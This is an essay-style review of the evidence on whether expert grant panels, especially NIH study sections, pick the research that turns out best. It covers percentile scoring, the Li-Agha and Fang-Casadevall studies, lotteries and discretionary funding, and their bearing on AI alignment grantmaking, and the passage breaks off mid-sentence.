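# Whether expert grant review panels identify the most promising research: the evidence and its bearing on AI alignment funding

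## How grant panels work and how their judgement can be tested

Most public research funders use grant peer review to decide what to pay for. Researchers send in written proposals, and the funder recruits a panel of other researchers who know the field to score them. The funder then pays for the best-scoring proposals until the money runs out. The point in the ranking where it runs out is the funding line. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite an estimate that more than 95% of British medical research funding goes through peer review.

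Funders that use grant panels assume that experts can tell from written plans which projects will turn into good research, and can do so better than chance or some cheaper rule. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, make the same assumption when they ask a handful of specialists to choose among proposals. Most of the evidence on whether they are right comes from older and much larger funders, especially the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research and reports an appropriation of $48.5 billion for fiscal 2025 (NIH, 2026).

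### One application's path through NIH

An application for an R01, NIH's standard grant for a single defined project of up to five years, goes to a review panel called a study section. At least three assigned reviewers from the panel write critiques of it. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), each also gives it a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

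The average of the preliminary scores determines whether the panel discusses an application. This step is called triage, and usually about half of the applications pass, but NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) sets the share at 30–35% for the round that ends in January 2027 because the agency has more than 35,000 applications to review. The middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed" and can still be funded.

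Suppose the imaginary application gets preliminary scores of 2, 3 and 4 and goes on to discussion by the panel, during which the assigned reviewers may change their minds. Every voting member, including those who wrote no critique, then privately scores it with a whole number from 1 to 9. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an NIH institute, NIH averages these scores, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. An average of 2.64 is rounded to 2.6, which gives a final score of 26.

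Some panels score more generously than others, so NIH converts most R01 scores into percentiles. An application's percentile is the percentage of applications reviewed by the same study section that scored as well or better. NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements* explains that the count covers the section's last three meetings. If the section reviewed 200 applications in that time and 24 of them, including this one, scored 26 or better, the application is at the 12th percentile. Lower percentiles are better. Percentiles also counteract what NIAID has called "priority score creep", reviewers' tendency to give better scores over the years.

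A percentile is easy to confuse with a success rate, which is the share of reviewed applications that win funding in a year. *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets*, from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), notes that the institute's success rate is usually higher than the percentiles of the applications it funds. One reason is that an application revised and resubmitted within the year counts once towards the success rate but twice towards the percentiles.

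The panel only advises. Staff at the relevant institute read the scores and critiques and draw up a funding plan, an advisory council considers it, and the institute's director decides. Until recently about half the institutes used a published or internal cutoff called a payline. For fiscal 2019 NIAID (2018) set its payline at the 14th percentile for R01s from established investigators, so it would very probably have funded an application at the 12th. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026 and to weigh scores alongside their priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of funds. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a blog post by a scientist who sits on NIH panels, puts the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20%. NIH had funded virtually every application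 down to roughly the 9th percentile, but in fiscal 2025 it did so only down to about the 4th, so our applicant at the 12th could no longer count on funding.

Even under paylines, the institutes did not follow the ranking strictly. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) covers 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded about 95% of those in the best ten percentiles and 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles. About 15% of its awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone.

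It is less clear what the final score measures than how it is calculated. Reviewers weigh importance, rigour and the applicant's abilities as they see fit, so the overall score is not a sum of separate scores for each. DrugMonkey adds that very few reviewers avoid shading their scores towards the result they want, since the score is how a panel tells the institute to fund something. A score is therefore partly a forecast of how the research will turn out and partly a vote on whether to fund it, but any study that compares scores with later results treats the whole score as a forecast.

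In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles, even to its own program staff, and to report broad categories instead. It argued in part that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may fail to distinguish applications ranked next to each other but still distinguish those at the top from those at the bottom. At the funding line, only the ability to distinguish close neighbours in the ranking matters much.

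### Four meanings of "most promising"

Nobody can check whether panels pick the most promising research without first deciding what that means. NIH asks its reviewers about impact, which NIAID defines as the likelihood that a project will exert a powerful influence on its field. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told a webinar whose transcript NIH (2026) published that the agency should judge its success by improved health and not by papers alone. A funder might reasonably want any of these:

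- the highest result on average;
- the best chance of a breakthrough;
- the greatest benefit per dollar;
- the greatest difference made by the grant, meaning the result with the money minus the result without it.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Proposal A would extend a proven method in a lab that other funders like. Proposal B would try an untested idea. Proposal C would reanalyse old data on a small budget. Suppose someone could measure the value of each proposal's results in points.

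| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1m | $1m | $0.2m |
| Average result if funded | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of a breakthrough | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Average result per $1m | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Average result if refused | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Difference made by the grant | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Ranking the three proposals by average results gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by the chance of a breakthrough gives B, A, C, and ranking by benefit per dollar gives C, A, B. Ranking by the difference the grant would make gives B, C, A, because somebody else would probably pay for A. A funder on a fixed budget might divide that difference by the cost, which gives C, B, A. The same facts therefore support five of the six possible orders, and two panels could rank the proposals in opposite orders without either misjudging the science.

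Research results are so lopsided that a good average is very different in practice from a good chance of a breakthrough. The science blog Nintil quotes figures from a study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of R01 grants from 1980 to 2008, in which the median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total and the mean was 291. A few very successful grants pull the mean up, and a panel that missed only those would still look competent on most of its decisions.

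The difference a grant makes is the hardest of the four to observe. Nintil raises this problem in discussing two American awards for scientists with strong records, the HHMI Investigator programme and the NIH Director's Pioneer Award. Winners go on to produce more highly cited work, but the funders may have picked people who would have done well anyway. A panel can therefore predict success accurately while funding work that would have succeeded without the grant.

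### Papers, citations and patents

Researchers cannot observe the value of research directly, so they count its outputs. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang et al., 2016) used the two most common measures: the number of papers that acknowledged a grant within five years of its approval, and the number of citations those papers had received by the end of 2013. The median grant in its data supported six papers.

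A count of papers gives a trivial paper the same weight as a landmark one. It also leaves out software, data, trained students and unpublished failed experiments, though hearing about a failure can save other labs years of work.

Citation counts help distinguish landmark papers from trivial ones, but they introduce other distortions. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite a paper because it helps their own case, and that striking positive findings attract more citations than equally relevant small or null ones. Some papers with over a thousand citations have failed to hold up. Lindner and Nakamura both worked at the NIH office that manages most of the agency's panels, so they had a stake in discrediting a measure that often makes panels look bad, but the complaint is common. Guthrie and colleagues, who had no such stake, also treat citation data as only a proxy for academic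 performance.

Changes over time can also distort the relationship between percentiles and citations. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, as Fang and colleagues point out, while funding lines grew stricter. Newer grants therefore tended to have both better percentiles and more citations, so an analysis that pooled the decades without adjusting for year would seem to show that panels had foresight even if they had none. Li and Agha guarded against this by comparing grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year.

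Patents are a closer measure of practical use, but they can take many years to appear, so any study with a cutoff date undercounts them. Much basic or theoretical work never leads to a patent.

A study's measure of success determines which meaning of "promising" it tests. Mean citations suit a definition based on the highest average result. The number of papers among the most-cited 0.1% or 1% is a rough measure of breakthroughs, and citations divided by award size are a rough measure of benefit per dollar. A count of a funded project's output cannot show what difference the grant made, because that requires knowing what the applicant would have done without it.

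### Agreement, accuracy and the missing results

Predictive validity is how well reviewers' scores for proposals predict the quality of the resulting research. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different reviewers' scores for the same proposal agree. Researchers often express reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance.

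Reliability is far easier to measure than validity, because it needs only a second opinion and no wait for results, but it cannot substitute for validity. Suppose a reviewer's score is *q* + *s* + *e*, where *q* is the proposal's real quality, *s* is an error that all the reviewers share and *e* is that reviewer's own error. If the individual errors are independent, averaging nine reviewers' scores cuts the typical individual error to a third of what it is for one reviewer, but leaves *s* unchanged. For example, nine reviewers who all learned the same technique may agree with one another because they all overrate proposals that use it.

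Disagreement among reviewers also does not prove that a panel's mean score is inaccurate, because independent mistakes partly cancel. But the mean hides the disagreement. In the NIH webinar, Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for grants to outside researchers, compared an application that three reviewers each score 3 with one that they score 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, the full panel might give both a final score of 30. We cannot tell whether the 1 in the second case carries information that the average discards until somebody looks at results.

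Showing that a panel penalises novelty also requires data on the results of the research. A novelty penalty is a reduction in a proposal's score for departing from existing work, beyond what its expected results justify. Untested ideas fail more often, so a panel that marks them down may be forecasting correctly.

However, a funder usually has scores for every application but outcomes only for those it funded. This causes range restriction, in which a measured correlation weakens because the data cover only a narrow band of cases. In the NIH data of Lindner and Nakamura, 97% of the funded applications had percentiles of 30 or better. They cite a screening test for trainee pilots whose correlation with success in training fell from 0.64 to 0.18 when only the top-scoring 13% of applicants could train. The test was as good as before, but the correlation fell because the low-scoring applicants,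 who were more likely to fail, were no longer in the data.

The few applications that were funded despite poor scores are an unreliable guide to how the unfunded ones with similar scores would have performed. NIH funded fewer than one in 32 applications between the 35th and 40th percentiles, and staff chose those because something about them stood out. Staff also negotiated changes before making awards. They cut budgets and durations, with larger cuts for worse scores, and applicants could fix weaknesses that the reviewers had found. As a result, some funded projects differed from the plans the panel had scored.

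Lindner and Nakamura conclude that correlations among funded grants are not valid tests of peer review. This is slightly too strong. Range restriction, hand-picked exceptions and repaired plans mostly make a panel's skill harder to detect, so a clear correlation among funded grants is still some evidence of skill, though a weak one shows little. Reduced funding could have the opposite effect. Fang and colleagues observe that awards made beyond the payline often came late and with reduced budgets. Those projects may have produced less simply because they had less money, which would make the panel's scores seem more predictive than they were.

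Tracking rejected applicants gives only limited evidence of a panel's judgement. If they publish less than the winners, the panel may have chosen well, or the winners may have done better because they had the money. Many of the rejected projects also never happen. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) recounts the psychiatrist Simon Wessely's point that journals reject research that has already been done, whereas a rejected grant proposal often describes a study that nobody will ever do.

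A clean test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores and then see how they turn out. No large funder has been willing to include its worst-scoring applications in such a test, though some have used lotteries to choose among good ones. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, wants NIH to publish the scores of all applications, funded or not, so that outsiders can at least see what it turns down.

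Another approach is to study a setting where rejected work can still be tracked. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, with every reviewer's score on record, and traced the later citations of 69.8% of them. This makes it possible to compare scores with outcomes for rejected work, but the reviewers were judging finished papers, whereas a grant panel has to judge a plan before anyone knows whether the experiment will work.

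## Four views of what panels can and cannot do

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and enough money for ten. It could fund the ten with the highest average panel scores. It could ask the panel to pick 25 good ones and choose ten of those by lottery. It could fund the top eight and let two reviewers each choose one more that their colleagues disliked. Or it could skip the panel and let one or two people choose who know the field well and probably know many of the applicants. Each option has serious defenders. They disagree partly about aims, since some care more about breakthroughs than about good averages, but mostly about what reviewers can know.

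### Fund from the top down

Most public funders already do roughly this. The best-known evidence for it is Danielle Li and Leila Agha's study of R01 grants, discussed earlier. According to Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, an interview with Agha, the two economists wanted to know whether panels reward the best proposals or just favour star scientists from famous institutions. If panels only favoured star scientists, a funder could save time by ranking applicants by their publication records. The case for panels therefore depends on scores adding information that isn't in the applicant's CV.

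On this view, reviewers who read proposals can detect some of the differences in how good the results will be, including some that the applicants' records do not reveal. Averaging several reviewers' scores removes part of their individual error. Proposals with better average scores will therefore tend to produce better results, and a funder that passes one over for a lower-scoring proposal of the same cost should expect to get less for its money.

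None of this requires scores to be accurate. If a panel comparing two proposals near the funding line picks the better one 55% of the time, it does slightly better than a coin flip, and a funder that has already paid for the reviews gets that advantage at no extra cost. The economist Lars Lefgren expressed a modest version of this view when he told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

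The same reasoning counts against letting one reviewer overrule the rest. Wang points out that if each score is the panel mean plus some error, then a lone enthusiast's score is above the mean only because of error.

Li and Agha did not conclude that NIH's system beats every alternative. Even if scores carry information, funding the best-scored proposals first is justified only if scores are still informative near the funding line and the errors reviewers share do not outweigh that information.

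### Screen, then draw lots

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, accept half of that argument. They think experts can weed out proposals that are infeasible, badly conceived or too slight to advance a field. They deny that experts can rank the remaining good proposals, partly because of the evidence in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, which they published with a colleague earlier that year. Reviewers who have to rank them anyway may fall back on an applicant's skill at writing proposals, or on their preferences for certain people, institutions and subjects.

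This problem gets worse when funding is scarce. A good proposal can survive one hostile reviewer if the funder can pay for half of its applications, but one is often enough to get it rejected if the funder can pay for only a tenth. A few reviewers serving four-year terms can then set the direction of a whole field. Fang and Casadevall call the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". If ranking the good proposals adds bias and no foresight, a funder would do better to choose among them at random.

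Their remedy is a partial lottery. If there were money for 10% of applications, reviewers would put the best 20–30% into a pool and a computer would draw the winners. Good proposals that lost would go into the next draw four months later, and each researcher could enter only one proposal at a time. Panels would no longer have to meet to argue over rankings, and would write critiques only of the proposals they turned down. Politicians could also see from the odds in the draw how much good research goes unfunded.

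Fang and Casadevall compare awarding grants by lottery to buying an index fund instead of paying a manager to pick shares. This comparison is weaker than the rest of their case, because share prices already reflect what informed traders think, so even someone who picks shares at random benefits from their judgement. Grant proposals have no prices, so a lottery among them lacks that benefit.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, make a narrower, statistical case. Two of the four worked for the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main research funder. A panel's mean score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and proposals just above and just below the funding line often have nearly the same mean. They therefore calculate an expected rank for each proposal, and how uncertain that rank is. The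 expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. A proposal that is certain to be better than all its rivals has an expected rank of 1, and one with an even chance against each of ten rivals has an expected rank of 6. The funder pays for proposals clearly above the line, rejects those clearly below it, and can draw lots among those whose range of plausible ranks includes the line.

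The size of the draw depends on how much certainty the funder demands. Heyard and colleagues use ranges with only a 50% chance of containing the true rank, and they acknowledge that this was a political choice to keep the draws small. The 95% ranges that scientists more often use would put many more proposals into the draw and make the scheme more like Fang and Casadevall's. A funder could try to break ties with extra criteria instead, but another SNSF study, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, points out that proposals can tie on those too.

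Another argument for lotteries, which does not depend on reviewers being biased, is that better reviewers will not help if the research itself is unpredictable. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the council thought it might be difficult, or even inappropriate, to score high-risk proposals with unpredictable outcomes.

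Adrian Barnett, one of their co-authors, makes the other argument. He thinks that scientists have tried and failed to rank proposals accurately, and that it is "unproductive and unscientific" to carry on. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) adds that a lottery is also an experiment. Its winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder can measure the effect of the grant by following both groups. The Australian funding agencies that he and his colleagues approached were strongly against the idea, and one staff member told them, "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing."

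### Let individuals overrule the average

Other critics think some reviewers can recognise exceptional proposals, but that the rest of the panel outweighs them. An opinion piece in Research Professional News argues that a funder that averages scores will support what the whole panel likes and usually reject anything controversial, because one pessimistic reviewer is enough to pull a proposal below the funding cutoff. Risky research is then rejected along with mediocre research.

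Averaging scores can let one reviewer veto a proposal that the others cannot rescue. Suppose three reviewers use NIH's scale, on which 1 is the best score, and the funder funds proposals with a mean of 2.5 or better. If two reviewers give a proposal a 1 and the third gives it a 6, the mean is 2.67 and the proposal fails. Its supporters could not have offset the 6, because the scale stops at 1. A proposal with scores of 2, 2 and 3 has a mean of 2.33 and is funded.

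A lone dissenter has less influence when the full panel votes, unless the dissenter persuades the others. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, fear that dissenters often do persuade the others, and that groupthink on a panel easily turns into shared negativity. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader maintain in *Choose Your Moments* that novel proposals are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If so, novel proposals would suffer most from these panel dynamics.

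Stephan and Franzoni also object to asking reviewers for a single score. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a result worth 90 points, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 10. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, point out that a reviewer may see this difference but have no way to record it. Stephan and Franzoni would have reviewers estimate value and probability separately, for the main aim and for any important by-products, and use a formula to combine the estimates. The formula gives both projects here 9 points, so it does not favour the bolder one. But separate estimates stop reviewers from treating a small chance as no chance, and let a funder that wants breakthroughs see which proposals might produce one.

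A champion vote is a simpler remedy. Each reviewer may get one proposal funded whatever the others think, as the Villum Foundation in Denmark and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany have allowed. The case for it depends both on panels being cautious and on the lone supporter knowing something about the proposal that is lost when reviewers' scores are averaged.

The US energy research agency ARPA-E gives individuals much more power. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how outside experts score and comment on each proposal, applicants reply, and a programme director then recommends which to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. Programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have no long career at the agency to protect by choosing safely. They can also balance risky projects against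 safer ones, which is hard for a panel that scores proposals one at a time. IFP, an American think tank, wants more agencies to give programme officers this power and to try champion votes.

Franzoni and Veugelers acknowledge that programme directors with individual discretion can be timid too. Supporters of this view often cite a comparison by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues between scientists in the HHMI Investigator programme and scientists funded by NIH. But Azoulay and colleagues warned that HHMI also gives longer grants and does not demand early results, so any difference in how adventurous the work is might come from those terms rather than from how the scientists were selected.

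### Rely on a few people who know the field

Holden Karnofsky took the case for discretion further in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, whose causes include risks from advanced AI. He judged grants by their expected value, so a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths was worth as much as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He therefore thought funders should not mind failure in itself, and he was open to grants more than 90% likely to fail.

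He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that it was unclear how many projects failed for each such success.

Karnofsky argues that as few people as possible should make funding decisions, and that the choice in each field should rest largely with whoever knows it best. He reasons that if a few big successes matter most, a funder needs people who can spot them early. An idea with strong evidence and wide expert support has probably attracted money already, while neglected ideas with huge potential tend to look odd or weak to most people. Seeing their merit takes deep knowledge, much of it hard to put in writing. A large group with different perspectives will compromise on a choice that is easy to defend.

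Those people usually know the applicants as well. Karnofsky was friends with many people who shared his interests, and lived with some of them. If he had made his friends recuse themselves, he would have lost advice from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a handful of grants do most of the good, missing one of them could be worse than making several poor grants to friends. He therefore prefers to manage conflicts of interest by having staff tell the decision-makers about their relationships, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who have no ties to the applicant. He admits that a funder run this way will look overconfident and underinformed, and may actually be both.

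Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the essay, is somewhat more cautious. The funder's staff suspect their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, so they sometimes choose a safer grant even when their estimates favor a riskier one. They also forecast each grant's chances and track how the forecasts turn out, which is a useful check on their judgment because they do not have to persuade a panel.

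The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, also compares itself to a venture capital firm but still averages reviewers' scores. It is run by the team behind the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the grantmaker EA Funds. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues read that assessment before adding their own scores, and the application passes if the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

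Averaging may make sense here even for a fund that wants hits. A bad grant can do harm, for example by speeding up AI development, whereas an investor in a failed start-up usually loses only the investment. A sceptical colleague may notice a danger that an enthusiast has missed, but colleagues who have just read the first manager's assessment may share its mistakes.

### The facts in dispute

Five factual questions divide these views:

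- **How well do scores predict results near the funding line?** Funding from the top down makes sense only if scores can separate good proposals from slightly better ones. Fang and Casadevall already grant that panels can tell good proposals from bad, so evidence that scores work across the whole range does not refute them.
- **How much of each decision is chance?** If a second panel would have funded a different ten proposals, applicants already face a lottery of sorts, though one that reviewers' shared tastes can tilt.
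- **Do panels impose a novelty penalty?** Champion votes and programme directors need more than a yes to this. The individuals who overrule a panel must also be able to tell the good novel ideas from the bad ones.
- **Does closeness to the field or the applicant improve judgement?** Fang and Casadevall count cronyism among the biases that a lottery would reduce. ARPA-E hands a proposal to another director when the first has a conflict of interest, while Karnofsky would often keep the applicant's friend involved.
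- **What does randomising cost?** If scores near the line carry no information, a draw gives up nothing and saves reviewers' time. If they carry some, every draw sacrifices a little expected quality. Applicants might also change their behaviour: *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* raises the worry that they would develop their ideas less thoroughly if luck had the last word.

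## Do better panel scores predict better research?

Among the NIH grants that Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied, those with better scores had better results on average. The difference was modest, and researchers have argued since 2015 about whether scores are any help to a panel choosing between two good proposals.

### Average results

Li and Agha analysed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, 56% of them new projects and the rest renewals. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that either acknowledged the grant or cited one of its papers. They left out rejected applications because the funding itself may help winners publish more.

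To find out whether scores add anything to the applicant's CV, Li and Agha fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which the expected number of citations equals

exp(*b* × percentile + controls)

where *b* describes the change that goes with one percentile point. With all the controls in place *b* was −0.0158, so each extra point (a worse score) went with about 1.6% fewer citations. One standard deviation of the scores was 10.17 points, and exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) is 0.85, a drop of about 15%.

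They added the controls in stages. The table gives the change in results for a score one standard deviation worse.

| What the comparison holds constant | Citations | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Also degrees, experience, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −14.8% | −7.3% |

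The second row compares only grants that the same study section reviewed in the same year. The publication record in the third row covers the five years before the application, including how many of the applicant's papers were among the most cited. Controlling for this record weakens the link with citations by about a fifth. The controls in the last row make almost no further difference. If panels had mainly been rewarding prestige or practice at writing proposals, those controls should have weakened the link much more.

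This is good evidence that reviewers know something that isn't in the CV, but weaker evidence that they learn it from the proposal. They may have heard about an applicant's unpublished results, or know whose work the field likes to cite. Li and Agha acknowledge that their controls cannot capture all such knowledge.

Scores were better still at predicting very successful papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers among the most-cited 5% of their year, 19% fewer among the top 1% and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents. But scores predicted highly cited papers almost only among the best-ranked grants. After adjusting for field and applicant, grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile, enough to double the average number per grant. Between the 20th and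 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004 papers per grant.

Panels showed no comparable skill at avoiding rarely cited work. Grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the less-cited half of the literature, and scores had no visible relationship with the number of papers in the bottom fifth.

### Individual grants

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants scored at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH's funding cutoffs have seldom gone beyond that, and tested how well scores predicted productivity among them.

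They divided these grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half, with the boundary at 128 citations. The average percentile was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the less-cited half. They then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen more-cited grant had a better score than a randomly chosen less-cited one, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

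Differences in percentile accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 334 (17%) earned no citations at all. That share is hard to interpret without the share for grants with worse scores. Some of the 334 may also have led to papers whose authors forgot to mention the grant, which the count would miss.

Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. They concluded that reviewers can pick out extremely strong applications but cannot rank those between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where most funding decisions fell.

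### How both can be right about the same data

Li and Agha measured how much average results change with panel scores, while Fang and colleagues measured how often scores correctly predict which of two grants will do better. When results vary enormously among grants with similar scores, better-scored grants can do better on average even if the scores are nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will do.

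As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithms of the citation counts in Li and Agha's data follow a bell curve, fitted to the counts' median of 116 and mean of 291. If two grants' scores are one standard deviation apart, the better-scored one would get about 17% more citations on average, but it would be cited more than the other only about 53 times in 100. NIH makes thousands of awards, so it would get most of that 17% by funding the better-scored grants. But a rejected applicant's work would have been cited more than such a rival's nearly half the time.

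The two analyses also covered different ranges of scores. The percentile scores of Li and Agha's grants had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Excluding grants beyond the 20th percentile reduced that to about 5.6, and grants with more similar scores are harder to tell apart.

Fang and colleagues went too far, however, in calling most applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles indistinguishable. They relied on finding no significant difference between grants one percentile point apart. With roughly 4,900 grants per percentile and a standard deviation of 574 citations in the full data, the difference between two neighbouring groups would have a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the 9.6 citations per point they estimated as the slope. Even if citations had fallen steadily from the 3rd percentile to the 20th, this test would usually have missed the difference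 between neighbours, so it cannot show that a grant at the 3rd percentile and one at the 18th have the same prospects.

### Smaller studies and results per dollar

Staff at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the part of NIH that pays for most heart research, have studied the institute's grants several times. *Percentile ranking and citation impact of a large cohort* (Danthi, Wu and Lauer, 2014) followed 1,492 of its R01 grants and found no consistent relationship between a grant's percentile ranking and its citations. *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014) adjusted the citation counts for field, year and type of article. Percentile rankings still didn't predict citations, but the applicants' earlier output did.

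At the heart institute, applicants' past papers apparently predicted results better than three written critiques and a committee meeting did. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, also found that past work predicts later output and impact, though imperfectly, across research fields. But Li and Agha found that panel scores remained informative after accounting for applicants' records, and their sample was about 90 times as large as the heart institute's. With only 1,492 grants and such variable results, the heart institute study could easily have missed a weak link between scores and results.

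*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) found a weak relationship between panel scores and citations in a larger sample of 6,873 new cardiovascular R01 grants from 1980 to 2011. The grants led to 62,468 articles, 22% of which were among the most-cited tenth for their topic, year and type. Better-scored grants produced somewhat more of these top articles, though the AUC was only 0.52 (0.5 is chance). They had also received more money, and the relationship disappeared when top articles were counted per million dollars spent.

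A funder with a fixed budget should care about results per dollar, but if doubling a grant doesn't double its citations, large grants will do poorly on this measure whatever the quality of the research. This put well-scored heart grants at a disadvantage, because they were larger. Li and Agha instead added award size to their controls, and the link between scores and citations barely changed. One explanation that fits both results is that the scores carry some information about quality, but NIH gives its best-scored applicants awards large enough to cancel their advantage in citations per dollar. If so, a funder could try making those awards smaller without changing how it ranks applicants.

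Some evidence from outside NIH supports this. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied a biomedical programme that they could not name because of confidentiality clauses. Reviewers scored 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006, and the programme funded 227. Funded projects with better scores earned more citations, and the difference was significant when the projects were split into two groups near the median score (p = 0.008). Larger awards did not earn more citations. Gallo and several of his colleagues worked for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which had run the panels, so they had an interest in the result.

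Their best-known figure, an R² of 0.44, measures how well scores predicted average citations, not the citations of individual grants. They averaged the citations of all the grants that shared a score, then fitted a line to the 21 averages. Averaging removed most of the scatter between individual grants, which raised the R². Their comparison of better- and worse-scored grants implies that scores explained only about 3% of the variation between individual grants.

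They also removed one grant as an outlier. It had a very good score and a very large number of citations, so removing it probably made the panels look slightly worse than they were. The removal is odd because citations in this programme were concentrated in a minority of grants, with 30% of the grants earning 89% of the citations.

### The 2009 stimulus

In 2009 Congress responded to the recession with the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used some of it to fund applications that had already missed the funding line, which gave researchers a rare chance to see what near misses would produce. NIH did not choose these applications at random, but the extra money became available for reasons unrelated to their quality.

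NHLBI planned to spend part of its share of the stimulus on R01 applications between the 15.1 and 25.0 percentiles. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 grants that the institute funded only because of the stimulus with 458 from the same year that had met its normal funding cutoff.

| | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
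| Median award | $1.87m | $1.03m |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Papers per grant by May 2014 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1m | 2.03 | 2.15 |

Citation impact is adjusted for subject, year and type of article. The slight lead of the below-the-line grants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61), and the two groups still had similar impact per dollar after Danthi and colleagues adjusted for other differences.

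The timing favoured the stimulus grants. The typical grant above the line was just finishing when the count closed in May 2014, so the calculation included its full cost but missed many of its last papers. The typical stimulus grant had ended about two years earlier. The stimulus grants were also smaller, which favours them on a per-dollar measure if returns diminish. The result still counts against the view that the funding line separates clearly better research from clearly worse research.

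*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) made the same comparison across the whole agency, which used stimulus money to fund 3,869 applications below the line in 2009 alone. These projects did worse. Their papers had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar, mostly because of the R01 grants. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the most-cited 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing at all. The heart institute's 165 stimulus grants are too few to detect a 14% gap reliably, so the two studies do not really conflict.

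Park and colleagues also found that the gap almost disappeared once they accounted for visible features such as team size, the team's recent grant money and its institution's past awards. In Li and Agha's data, most of the link remained after such controls. The studies used different controls, and Park and colleagues compared funding decisions instead of scores, so the contrast may not mean much. But it would make sense if reviewers had real insight into the few best proposals and relied on the applicant's credentials to separate the rest.

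### What the missing proposals could hide

Lindner and Nakamura reject all such correlations as tests of peer review, because of range restriction, hand-picked exceptions and repaired plans. A standard formula gives the likely effect of range restriction:

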